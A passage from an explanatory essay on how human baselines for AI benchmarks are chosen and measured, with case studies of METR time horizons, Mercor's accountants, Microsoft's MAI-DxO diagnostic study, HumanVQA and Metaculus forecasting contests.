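The gap in measured human times is largest for tasks rated at eight hours or more. METR had measured times for six of the 14 such tasks in its original collection but only five of the 31 in Time Horizon 1.1, and used estimates for the rest. It relied mostly on estimates again in November, when Kinniment and colleagues said that models' research abilities were "getting harder to measure".

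An expert's estimate is far cheaper than a human baseline and still puts tasks on a scale of hours. But it doesn't show that anyone can do the task in that time, or at all. Even people who know the work well can misjudge the time by a fair amount, as the forecasts in METR's developer study showed. These errors partly cancel out over many tasks if experts don't consistently guess too high or too low, but too few long tasks have measured times to check whether they do.

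### Twelve accountants against Claude

Some researchers think that suitable people will become even harder to find. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data and tests for AI developers, argues this from its own study. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes how Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants, with an average of five and a half years' experience, to do simplified versions of tasks from its accounting benchmark. Each accountant worked on four month-end closes, in which a company finalises its books for the month. They had to find the right numbers in the company's files, do the calculations and hand in a table of results.

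| | Accountants without AI | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | about 37% | 100% |
| Time per attempt | mostly 30 to 180 minutes | under 10 minutes |
| Cost per criterion met | $10.35 | $0.21 |

Claude got full marks on all 20 of its attempts, and other leading models also scored at or near 100%. Mercor had planned to study how much AI helps accountants, but could not measure this because the models' scores were already so high.

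The accountants' 37% is largely a product of the test's design and doesn't measure how often accountants get their sums right at work. Mercor's task writers originally set out to stump AI models, so they added requirements that were easy to miss and that built on each other. If a final figure depends on ten numbers and an accountant gets each one right 90% of the time, the figure will be right only about 35% of the time. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no experience of the company from earlier months. The task writers expected low scores, 30% for a junior accountant and 55% for a mid-level one. Barton accepts most of this and says the study doesn't mean accountants are replaceable.

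Even so, the gap is too large to be explained by the 12 accountants being unusually weak. Leading models are clearly better at careful, well-defined work with a large set of files than these professionals were under the same restrictions.

Barton concludes more broadly from the study that the hardest benchmarks should measure work that used to be impossible or too expensive, rather than how well AI does existing human work. Barton's reason is that some tasks now take many experts tens of hours to build, and no single person could complete them without similar time and help. Cars, similarly, are useful because they go faster than anyone can run. Mercor would benefit from this change, since it can supply the teams of experts needed to build such tasks.

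The comparison with cars is also flawed. A car's speed is useful without a human runner for comparison, because a driver can use miles per hour to work out when they will arrive, but a benchmark percentage has no comparable unit. GPT-5's score of about 69% on Mercor's tasks would look mediocre if nobody had tested the accountants, but it is nearly twice their average. Mercor could show that its tasks had become too hard for these accountants only because it had paid them to try.

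### Mistakes in the experts' own answers

TheoPhysEval is a stronger example of a test with too few qualified people for a human comparison. Chandra and colleagues asked specialists for the hardest problems in their areas and kept the ones that AI could solve, so the collection should be closer to ordinary research calculations than one designed to make models fail. A co-author of the paper on which one problem was based took about a day to solve it. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before modern agents, the few other experts with the right background would have needed several days.

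Nobody has a human score for the whole test, and one would be very hard to get. The problems range from fluid flow to black holes, and Chandra and colleagues don't believe any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. A baseline would need a team of specialists solving problems they hadn't contributed.

Several of the answers counted as correct in Astra's final score initially seemed wrong because the original solutions contained subtle errors. Chandra and colleagues discovered this by consulting the specialists, who corrected the solutions. If the researchers had trusted the original answer key, they would have marked Astra down for correct answers. As models improve, more of their apparent mistakes on expert-written tests may be errors in the experts' solutions.

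Specialists still checked the disputed solutions and confirmed the corrections. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so experts may be able to judge work that they couldn't have done themselves in a reasonable time. Human judgement could therefore stay useful in testing long after human scores become too expensive to collect or too low to be interesting.

Judging what the near-perfect score means for research also required physicists. In research, a well-defined calculation comes only after someone has built a theory, asked a good question about it and worked out how to calculate the answer. Chandra and colleagues report an impression from experience, not a measurement, that agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a related one when the first proves too hard.

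For its November results, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The claim that tasks are exceeding what people can do is therefore most convincing for work with answers that are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found progress speeding up mainly in such work, specifically programming and mathematics.

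### A higher rank and the same verdict

Epoch's tests show that a model's ranking can reveal little about its usefulness. In October, Fable 5.1 had an ECI of 166 and fell short of what Epoch expects of its employees. In November, Fable 5.2 scored about eight points higher. When the index began, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so by that rule the newer model's horizon would be about three times as long. Yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in Epoch's November test of real work met that standard for employees, not even the two at the top of the index.

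The newer model may still be more useful. A pass-or-fail verdict can hide a real improvement, such as a draft that takes one hour to fix instead of three. The index can't show whether that happened. To find out, someone at Epoch would have to fix both drafts and time the work.

The same limit applies to questions about danger. The cybersecurity version of ECI can show that open-weight models are half a year behind closed ones, but not whether either kind could break into a well-defended company, or whether an amateur could use one to do it. That gap would be worrying if the closed models were already dangerous six months ago, and reassuring if they weren't.

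## Which people should set the standard

A human score makes an AI's score easier to interpret, but that human score depends on who takes the test. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) created GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and gave the questions to two groups of people. Those who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the question's field scored 65%. Highly educated people from other fields could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question on average, but they scored 34%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

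GPT-4 scored 39% at the time, higher than clever outsiders with a search engine but far lower than specialists, so whether it was above human level depended on which group set the standard. The best models have long since passed both groups, but newer tests have the same ambiguity.

The specialists' score rose from 65% to 74% when Rein and colleagues left out clear mistakes that the specialists recognised afterwards. Low scores among experts aren't unusual on tests designed to be hard. For example, virologists averaged about 22% on one set of laboratory problems matched to their own specialities.

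"Expert" can also mean someone with an unusual combination of skills. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biology tasks for AI agents, recruited people with a doctorate in a field such as molecular biology, or equivalent industry experience. They also needed at least a year of laboratory-related experience in molecular biology or cloning and two years of Python programming. An excellent biologist who couldn't program might have scored close to zero, and that score would have been a poor measure of their skill in biology. This is why *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to name the specific field of anyone they call an expert.

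### When there is no expert to ask

Specialists can check an answer in chemistry, but it is less clear who counts as a specialist on whether a joke is dark or a remark is supportive. Many benchmarks still have one official answer to such questions, so the people who wrote the answers set the standard.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, tested whether people agree with the answers that benchmarks treat as correct. They took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, moral judgement and what characters in a story believe. They recruited 117 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and paid them $15 an hour. Participants rated each possible answer from 0 to 100 and said how confident they were. Each item got about ten responses.

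On average, people's responses matched the official answer 69.7% of the time. Agreement was highest on simple ethical questions, at 88%. On judging whether a remark is supportive, it was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. One of the remarks was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." Its official label is "unsupportive", but participants rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average, and their ratings varied widely.

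A model that scored 90% on this task would be 45 points above the human score, but this would show only that it agrees with the benchmark's authors more often than the public does, perhaps because it has learned the authors' labelling habits. Ying and colleagues recommend comparing the whole spread of a model's answers with that of people's answers. They limit this advice to tests of whether AI thinks or behaves like people. It would make little sense in mathematics, where nobody wants a model to reproduce common mistakes.

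The sample for each benchmark is small, and using a slider isn't quite the same task as choosing an answer. Even so, if members of the public do worse than chance, the problem is much more likely to be the labels than the public's ability to recognise support.

SQuAD's human score has a milder form of the same problem, because it depends on how closely crowd workers' answers overlap. A careful reader who marked a longer phrase than the others would lose points.

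### Knowing the project

People differ in how well they know a project as well as in skill. Someone who has worked on it for years knows where things are and why they are that way, while a newcomer with the same training has to learn this.

Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the people who maintain METR's code on a small set of real problems from that code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them.

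They gave the same problems to AI agents. The agents did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would. That supports METR's decision to time low-context people, since an agent also hasn't worked on the project before. It also means a maintainer can easily overestimate what an agent can do, because a job that takes the maintainer ten minutes may be beyond an agent with a one-hour time horizon.

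A factor of 5 to 18 is large even compared with the speed of AI progress. It equals 2.3 to 4.2 doublings of a time horizon, which take 16 to 29 months at METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months, or roughly 8 to 15 months at the rate of about 110 days reported in November 2026. A forecast of when AI will do "a day's work" could move by a year or more depending on which worker's day it refers to. The gap probably shrinks on longer jobs, because a contractor who spends weeks on a project gets to know it. The factor also comes from one organisation's code, which may be unusually hard for outsiders to follow.

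Mercor's accountants were in the contractors' position, and the developers in METR's first uplift study were in the maintainers'.

Researchers can give newcomers some of the missing background. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems plan research experiments, recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks. It paid each person to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review. They knew only roughly what problem they would get, so they could refresh their knowledge but not work on the solution beforehand. This preparation makes the baseline harder to beat. It also arguably makes the comparison fairer, because models are trained on much of the literature.

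### Pay and effort

People also need a reason to try. Tedeschi and colleagues found that pay for the workers behind SuperGLUE's human scores varied a lot from task to task, and they suspect that low pay made some of the scores worse. They also found that some of the original papers didn't report pay, and that many left out the number of people who took part, their backgrounds and their training.

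The form of payment can matter as well as the amount. ABC-Bench paid $200 for each finished task, with a limit of five hours. Someone who finished in two hours earned $100 an hour, while someone who used all five earned $40. Paying by the task gives people a reason to finish, but also to stop checking their work. Hourly pay rewards slowness, which is a problem if the researchers are measuring time. A bonus for correct answers would encourage accuracy, though it might tempt people to look up answers or use AI.

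It is unclear how much all this changes scores, because researchers rarely pay similar people different rates for the same test. The effects of skill and familiarity are easier to measure.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system and its doctors

Permitted tools have a clearer effect, and the best example is a dispute over a medical AI. The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is a scaffold in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and another objects to expensive tests that would add little.

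In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested doctors and AI systems on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them because they are difficult and instructive. The test is more realistic than a medical exam because the doctor or AI starts with only two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to make a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file provides only the information requested. If someone orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the model invents a plausible result, since a missing result could reveal that the test was unnecessary. Another model grades the diagnosis and counts it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the published diagnosis.

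For the human baseline, the researchers recruited 21 physicians from the US and the UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were generalists in hospitals. They attempted the 56 most recent cases through the same text interface as the AI but could not use search engines, language models or other online sources of medical information. Their average accuracy was 19.9%, while MAI-DxO reached 85.5% at its most accurate setting.

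King and Nori's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025), described this as more than four times the rate of "a group of experienced physicians". News reports such as Mikhail's *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases* (2025) shortened it to four times more accurate than doctors.

Doctors immediately objected to the comparison. In posts reproduced on the blog New Savanna (2025), Dominic Ng called it "rigged" and likened it to testing a chef who can't use recipes or taste the food. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) also objected that the doctors had no access to textbooks or colleagues. They added that 21 generalists were too few to represent human ability and that such unusual cases don't represent ordinary practice.

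Nori and colleagues at Microsoft imposed the ban because the cases are online, where a physician might have found the published answers, and because some search engines now display AI-written summaries. But the ban also took away tools that doctors use every day, so the 19.9% measures what generalists can diagnose from memory. The researchers acknowledged this in the preprint and called their physician results a first approximation.

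The version published in *Science* in October 2026 added physicians who could use textbooks and the internet. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, gives the main results:

| | Physicians | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult journal cases, physicians without references | 22% | 83% |
| Difficult journal cases, physicians with textbooks and internet | 36% | 83% |
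| Cases from US emergency admissions | 47% | 80% |

The critics were right that references matter. Physicians who had them scored 36%, 14 points higher than those who didn't, and the system's advantage fell from nearly four times the physicians' accuracy to 2.3 times. But references closed less than a quarter of the 61-point gap between physicians and the system. The 36% is too high if any of the physicians found the original cases online.

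The system's lead doesn't come just from ordering more tests. In the 2025 study, the physicians' visits and tests cost an average of $2,963 per case, while a cheaper setting of MAI-DxO was right 79.9% of the time at about $2,400. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) reports that the system's diagnoses also cost less than the physicians' in the new study.

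Emergency cases partly address the complaint about rare diseases, and the gap is smaller in those cases. The 2025 test included no healthy patients, so it couldn't show how often the system would send someone with a simple headache for a brain scan. Emergency admissions probably include few such people too.

The remaining objection concerns the physicians' skill, since those in both studies were generalists. 박 cites the technology site TechCrunch's point that specialists or teams would handle cases this hard in a real hospital. Nori and colleagues had already asked whether the right comparison is an individual physician or a whole hospital team, and argued that no single doctor could be expected to master the full range of the journal's cases.

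A specialist baseline would be hard to set up, because choosing the right specialist is part of the diagnosis. Sending every cancer case to a cancer specialist would tell the specialist that the patient has cancer. A team of generalists and specialists wouldn't have this problem, but would cost far more. Its score might also be much higher than 36%, because doctors did eventually diagnose the original patients, though they had more time and could examine them in person.

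Letting doctors use all their normal tools also causes a problem because those tools increasingly include AI. OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% in the 2025 test without Microsoft's scaffold. A physician who could consult o3 might have come close to that score just by copying its answers, and the result would no longer be a human baseline. To avoid this problem, TasteVal uses the same AI model to write code for the people and the systems under test, but doesn't let people use AI to design the experiments or interpret the results, which are the skills the test measures.

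### The average, the best and the group

Once researchers have chosen the people, they still have to turn many results into one score. ABC-Bench reports its experts' average. The physicians in Microsoft's 2025 study averaged 19.9%, but the best of them scored 41%. The AI system MAI-DxO scored 85.5%, which is more than four times the physicians' average and about twice the best physician's score.

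The best score in a group is partly luck. The 21 physicians completed about 36 cases each on average. If they had all been equally good, the top scorer would still probably have got about a third of the cases right. The actual top score was 41%, so the physicians probably did differ in ability, but the top scorer would likely score lower than 41% on new cases.

TasteVal uses a stricter standard. At least two experts attempt each task, and the baseline is the best attempt by any of them on that task. If one expert scores 80 on a first task and 40 on a second, and another scores 40 and 80, each averages 60 but the baseline is 80. A model that scored 70 on both tasks would beat both experts overall but fall short of the baseline. This standard is sensible for testing whether AI can match the best work from a small pool of experts, but less useful for testing whether AI is better than a typical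 expert. Adding more experts can raise the baseline but never lower it.

Majority votes, which GLUE used, combine people in another way. They can raise or lower the human score, depending on how hard the questions are. If five people answer independently, the results are:

| | Each person is right 70% of the time | Each person is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 70% | 40% |
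| Majority of five | 84% | 32% |
| At least one of five | 99.8% | 92% |

The table assumes that every answer is either right or wrong and that a vote succeeds only if a majority picks the right answer. Real people tend to make the same mistakes, so the differences are usually smaller. But a vote can make people look worse on questions that only a minority can answer, which are the questions that make up hard benchmarks. The last row also overstates what a group can do in practice, because a group with one correct member still has to work out which member that is.

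In some contests, the best person should set the standard. IBM's Deep Blue became famous in 1997 for beating Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. Beating an average club player would not have been notable. "Superhuman" normally means better than every person, but on most AI benchmarks it has meant better than the average of whoever the researchers could recruit.

### Choosing people to fit the question

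Someone thinking of replacing people with AI should compare it with whoever would otherwise do the work, with their usual tools and knowledge of the job. A company that would hire a freelancer to fix its software should look at the contractors' times, and a company with its own maintainers should look at theirs. In medicine, the generalists with references are a reasonable standard for a remote clinic with no specialists within reach, one of the settings where Nori and colleagues expect the technology to be useful. They are a poor standard for a large hospital. The best person in the world is seldom a relevant standard for either, since neither could hire that person.

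When a system is meant to assist people, its intended users should set the standard, and the right comparison is an uplift study. MAI-DxO's 83% doesn't show how often a generalist would be right after consulting it, because people using a model can do much worse than the model does alone, as in the trial of chatbots with the British public. The right group also depends on the task. According to Lapid, Microsoft and a Boston hospital will next test whether the tool can sort patients in emergency waiting rooms by urgency. Nurses usually do that, so neither of the physicians' scores would be the right standard.

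Testing whether a model is dangerous often requires two groups of people, experts and novices. STREAM (ChemBio) considers experts the most informative baseline for chemical and biological tests, because people often treat expert-level performance as the threshold for a highly capable model. Matching experts would show that a model has knowledge that few people have, but testing whether an amateur could use that knowledge requires novices.

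Comparing a system with weak doctors may lead a hospital to trust it too much, while comparing a model with exceptional experts may lead a safety team to worry too little. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both regard a system that could automate a junior AI researcher's work as high-risk. A model could lose to the best of TasteVal's experts on every task and still be good enough to do that job.

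## Giving people and models the same test

Even well-chosen people can produce a misleading human score if they take the test under different conditions from the model. In Microsoft's medical studies, for example, doctors who had reference materials scored higher than doctors who didn't.

### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes what a person, animal or machine knows or can do (competence) from what it does when tested (performance), a distinction borrowed from linguistics and child psychology. A failure may come from the test conditions rather than a lack of ability.

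Babies, for example, may know that things fall but still drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands. So psychologists test what they know with puppet shows in which some objects float without support. Babies stare longer at the floating objects, which suggests that they expected those objects to fall.

Sometimes a fairer test confirms the failure. Chimpanzees that grow up near people don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure is better evidence that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language than their failure to speak, because signing doesn't require a vocal tract.

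Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons between people and image-recognition programs fairer. One is to give the program a human limitation. Tiny changes to a picture of a cat can make a program label it a dog, although people see no difference. When researchers made programs view pictures through a simulated retina, the changes that still fooled the programs also made the cat look doglike to people. People who saw the picture only briefly called it a dog.

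Researchers can also test people under the same limitation as a program. Programs that have to choose from a fixed list of labels sometimes make seemingly bizarre choices, such as labeling a meaningless pattern a crossword puzzle. When people had to choose from the same labels, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

The third way is to give people and models different versions of the task. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but below a certain size their accuracy drops sharply. In one study, models seemed to get worse gradually, but the researchers had selected the pieces by testing people. When another team selected pieces by testing the models, the models' accuracy dropped sharply too.

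Firestone argues that test conditions don't explain one failure. Nine networks could learn to tell whether two shapes touch or whether one is inside the other, but did little better than guessing at whether two shapes were the same. Those networks are much older than today's models, so the result doesn't show what current AI can do.

People's failures need the same scrutiny as models' failures, and so do assumptions about how well people would do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated idea of human ability. Before taking a model's mistake as proof that it doesn't understand a question, an evaluator should check how many people make the same mistake.

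Whether performance or competence matters more depends on who will use the results. A hospital buying a diagnostic system needs to know how well it performs under the hospital's own conditions, even if it could do better under others. A safety team has more reason to care about competence, because someone else may find conditions in which the model does better.

### What to match and what to report

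Instructions are the easiest condition to match, and METR gives people and agents the same ones. Practice is much harder to match, because a model may have trained on thousands of similar tasks and no human baseliner could do the same. Researchers can therefore only report how much preparation people had. The interface can favour either side, since a model can read a long file almost instantly but may have trouble finding a button on a screen.

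Human completion times depend on which tools people may use. *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that METR let the people who attempted RE-Bench use language models. That analysis estimates horizons on a different set of machine-learning problems and defines its human times as those of a typical AI researcher working without AI. Help from AI shortens the human times, which lowers the horizon of any given model. Both rules are reasonable, but horizons measured under different rules aren't comparable.

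Time, attempts and cost are hard to match all at once. Suppose a person earns $50 an hour, spends eight hours on a task and succeeds half the time, while an agent's run costs $10 and succeeds 5% of the time.

| | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt each | 50% | 5% |
| $400 each | 50% (one attempt) | 87% (at least one success in 40 runs) |

The person is far ahead when each gets one attempt, but giving both the same budget puts the agent far ahead. The 87% is useful only if someone can tell which of the 40 runs succeeded. It also assumes that the runs are independent. In METR's data, an agent usually gets the same result each time it repeats a task, so extra runs would often raise the success rate by less.

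Repeating a test doesn't by itself favour the model. METR runs each agent several times and counts every run, which makes the estimate of its performance more precise without raising it. Comparing a model's best run with a person's only attempt would be unfair.

Researchers should score people and models the same way, and combine the results the same way. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to justify summarising human performance with anything other than an average or the measure they use for the model. If there is no human baseline, it asks them to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and to give another point of reference, such as earlier models' scores or experts' judgements.

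### HumanVQA: the same pictures under four conditions

Most benchmark papers report too little for a reader to tell whether people and models were tested under the same conditions. For *HumanVQA*, published in November 2026, researchers at the California Institute of Technology checked 101 reports on benchmarks that ask questions about images. Of the 49 that gave a human baseline, 28 didn't state how many people took part, only one mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. The researchers note that the original studies may have been careful even though their reports omit these details.

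They then tested how much such details matter, using 960 questions from ten benchmarks and 153 participants. People saw each picture either for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too short to move the eyes, or for as long as they wanted. The question appeared either before the picture or only after it. In the main experiment every question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The online participants' average accuracy was:

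| | Question only after the picture | Question before the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Picture shown for 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| Picture shown for as long as the person wanted | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Twenty models answered the same questions. Thirteen beat the people who saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and got the question afterwards. Only six beat the people who saw the question first and had unlimited time. On RealWorldQA, a benchmark of questions about everyday scenes, people scored 24 points higher in their best condition than in their worst.

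Few researchers would base a benchmark's human score on an 80-millisecond glimpse, so most real studies would produce a smaller contrast than the one between 13 models and six. The bottom row of the table is more relevant, because a careful researcher could easily show people the picture before the question. This alone lowered their scores by about five points, which is enough to reverse a close comparison.

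The number of possible answers mattered more. When the researchers restored the original options on questions that originally had more than two, people's scores fell by 16 to 21 points and models' by 18 to 26. A comparison would therefore be badly unfair to a model if it chose among five answers while people chose between two.

Some published human scores were also much higher than any the researchers obtained. On V\*, which asks about small details in large images, the published figure is 99%, but participants reached only 61% in their best condition. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the published one covers the whole benchmark in its original format and the new one covers 96 of its questions. Participants also couldn't zoom in, and some details may have been too small to see on their screens. On one V\* question, 13 of the 14 models that process the image and question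 together answered correctly, while at most two in five people did in any condition. This illustrates Firestone's distinction, because the people probably understood the question but couldn't see the detail.

The researchers recommend showing people the question first, giving them unlimited time and reporting the display conditions. For tests of fine detail, they would either let people zoom in or label the score as limited by the display.

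### Failed attempts and small groups

Researchers who test the same people under the same conditions can still report different human baselines if they treat failures differently. For example, three of five people might finish a task in one, two and four hours, while the other two give up after eight.

In one example, three people complete a task in 1, 2 and 4 hours, and two others fail after eight hours. If the researchers use only the successful attempts, as METR does, the human time is the geometric mean of 1, 2 and 4, which is two hours. If they count each failure as "longer than eight hours" and take the median of all five times, it is four hours.

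The median works here because it doesn't depend on how much longer the two people who failed would have taken. But if a third person had given up, the median would be "more than eight hours". This would happen on many of METR's longer tasks, since people failed nearly half of their attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can still produce a figure, but only by assuming how the missing times are distributed.

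METR leaves failures out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Someone who misreads the instructions and submits the wrong file after an hour hasn't shown that the task takes more than an hour, so not every failure should be treated as a lower limit on the task's length. But leaving out all failures makes tasks look shorter if the people who give up would generally have been slow.

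The times of successful attempts also vary a lot. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When METR has only an expert's estimate, the factor is four. If two of the usual four attempts at a task succeed, METR's figures imply that the geometric mean of their times has an 80% chance of being within a factor of two of the true length, so a task listed at four hours could easily be a two-hour or an eight-hour task.

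When the result is a score, the main concern is how many people took the test. The 95% confidence interval for an average is roughly

average ± t × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of people's scores, n is the number of people and t depends on n. With 12 people and a standard deviation of 25 points, t is 2.2 and the interval is ±16 points. If the 12 people average 60%, the average for everyone like them could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 76%. A model that scored 70% might be better or worse than such people. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would take about 100 people.

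Asking the same 12 people more questions doesn't solve this problem. If each person answers 100 questions, treating the 1,200 answers as independent would give an interval of about ±3 points, but that is valid only if the answers vary as much as those of 1,200 different people. If one of the 12 is unusually good, that person's 100 answers together raise the average.

This matters less for HumanVQA's comparison of viewing conditions, because each participant in the main experiment worked under all four.

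### Tasks that models fail

Researchers can also bias a comparison before anyone takes the test. Benchmark makers often run a current model on a large set of questions and discard those it gets right, so the test stays difficult for longer.

Suppose that a model and a group of people would each get 60% of 1,000 questions right, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The researchers keep only the 400 questions that the model got wrong. On these questions, people would still score 60%, but the model would score zero. A second model that is equally accurate but makes unrelated mistakes would also score 60%. A reader would think that people were far ahead of the first model and that the second had caught up, although all three would score 60% on the full 1,000 questions.

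In practice, the difference is usually smaller because hard questions tend to be hard for everyone, so the people and the second model would also do worse on the remaining 400 questions than on the full set. Keeping problems that AI could solve has the opposite effect. TheoPhysEval did this with physics problems, which probably makes models look better than they are. Researchers can avoid both biases by selecting tasks before they look at any model's results.

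METR acknowledges that its preference for tasks that models can't do yet could bias its results, although it tries to make its tasks equally fair to people and models. A few tasks can also strongly affect the results. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out reduces Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven. Most of the drop comes from the five RE-Bench tasks, on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop just reflects the influence of a few tasks.

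### How much METR's trend depends on its human times

METR's horizons could be far off because the human times are so uncertain. ErnestScribbler's November 2026 recalculation changed doubling times by less than 10%, but counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

Random errors in the human times probably make the best models' horizons too long. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many that people happened to do slowly or that experts overestimated, so their true lengths are probably shorter. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the data, measuring the effect and extrapolating backwards to no noise. The result suggested that these horizons should be about 30% shorter, but METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

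Counting failures lengthens the horizons and removing noise shortens them, so the two corrections may roughly cancel for the best models. But they come from separate analyses, and neither is precise. Unusually fast or slow baseliners could also shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a single horizon is best treated as correct only to within a factor of two or three.

### Comparing models with people who also fail

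METR's headline figure, the 50% horizon, requires a model to succeed half the time, although people succeeded in only about half of their attempts at the longer tasks. Some critics think the standard should be people's success rate. If 30% of people finish a very long task and a model finishes it 40% of the time, the model does better than people, but the task still counts as beyond its 50% horizon.

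Under this alternative, a model's horizon is the length of the longest task on which it is more reliable than METR's baseliners. GPT-5's horizon rises from 2.3 hours to about 4.5, and the horizon appears to double about every two months across models instead of every seven.

People's success rates fall as tasks get longer, as models' do, so the horizon depends on where the two curves cross. When the curves are nearly parallel, a small change in either one moves the crossing point a long way. In one calculation with METR's data, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. That horizon would have been 36 minutes if people with better incentives had done about twice as well on the longest tasks.

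The critics' question is sensible, since an employer choosing between a person and a model should know how often each one fails. But METR's data are not enough to answer it. METR recruited people to find out how long tasks take, and if many of them failed for reasons unrelated to competence, their success rate is a poor measure of it. Answering the question would require a new baseline in which people had strong reasons to finish.

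### Metaculus: bots against professional forecasters

Forecasting suits this kind of comparison because neither people nor models can look up the answer, and their forecasts can later be checked against what happened. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has run contests between AI systems ("bots") and its professional forecasters ("Pros") since 2024. The bots are models in scaffolds that search for news and combine several forecasts.

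*FutureEval Spring Results* describes an early 2026 contest whose design avoids many of the problems above. Ten Pros and the bots forecast the same 99 questions, including one about the average price of petrol in the United States in April. Metaculus picked these questions at random from those it was about to give the bots, so it didn't favour questions that bots find hard. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

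Metaculus also chose both teams for their performance on other questions. The Pros had excellent records on earlier questions, and the bot team was the ten bots, out of 173, that did best on a separate set. If Metaculus had chosen the bots by their results on the 99 shared questions, it would have picked some that had just been lucky.

For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability)

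where both probabilities are for what actually happened. If the Pros gave an event a 70% chance, the bots gave it 60% and it happened, the bots score −15. If it didn't happen, the probabilities are 40% and 30%, and the bots score +29. Zero means that the teams did equally well.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
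| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

An average of −20 is like the bots giving a 57% chance to events that happened when the Pros gave them 70%. At −0.26, the bots' figure would be 69.8%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that if the teams were equal, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equal. The spring data were compatible with anything from a Pro lead of about five points to a bot lead of about two.

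The scoring rule also affects the result. In spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, which would be a clear win if Metaculus counted questions. But the average was close to zero because the bots often won by larger margins.

Some conditions still differed. The Pros had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots had only the last hour and a half, but this meant they always had the latest news, while a Pro who had answered on the first day would have had to come back and update. The bots also had an advantage on some questions with whole-number answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month. They submitted their forecasts through code and could put all their probability on whole numbers, while people had to draw a curve on the screen and so put some of theirs on fractions. Metaculus changed the format of those questions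 when it discovered this.

The result of even a well-matched contest depends on which AI systems take part. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the Pros, far below the −0.26 of the best ten. Scaffolds have also become more important. A simple bot that Metaculus built around one standard prompt came second among the bots in the second quarter of 2025, but the best such bot came 18th in spring 2026. Testing only simple bots would now understate what AI can do. The best people also did better individually than the team result suggests. Wilson reports that four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in summer.

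Another contest produced a similar result, which was disputed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared models with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, a company that sells such people's forecasts, replied in *Not So Fast* that the comparison was fundamentally flawed. It said it hadn't found models to be as good in its own client work, although its sample was small. It also cited Metaculus's earlier contests, in which the Pros had led by a large margin. Metaculus published the much closer spring result in September.

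## Whether test results carry over to real work

Forecasting is unusual because the test is also the real task. In most other work, researchers must simplify a task to score it, and the biggest disagreement among the four approaches is over how much this loses. METR's time horizons are a reasonable guide to what an employer could give an agent to do if the loss is small, but if it is large, models could keep achieving record scores without becoming much more useful at work.

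### Sixteen kinds of mess

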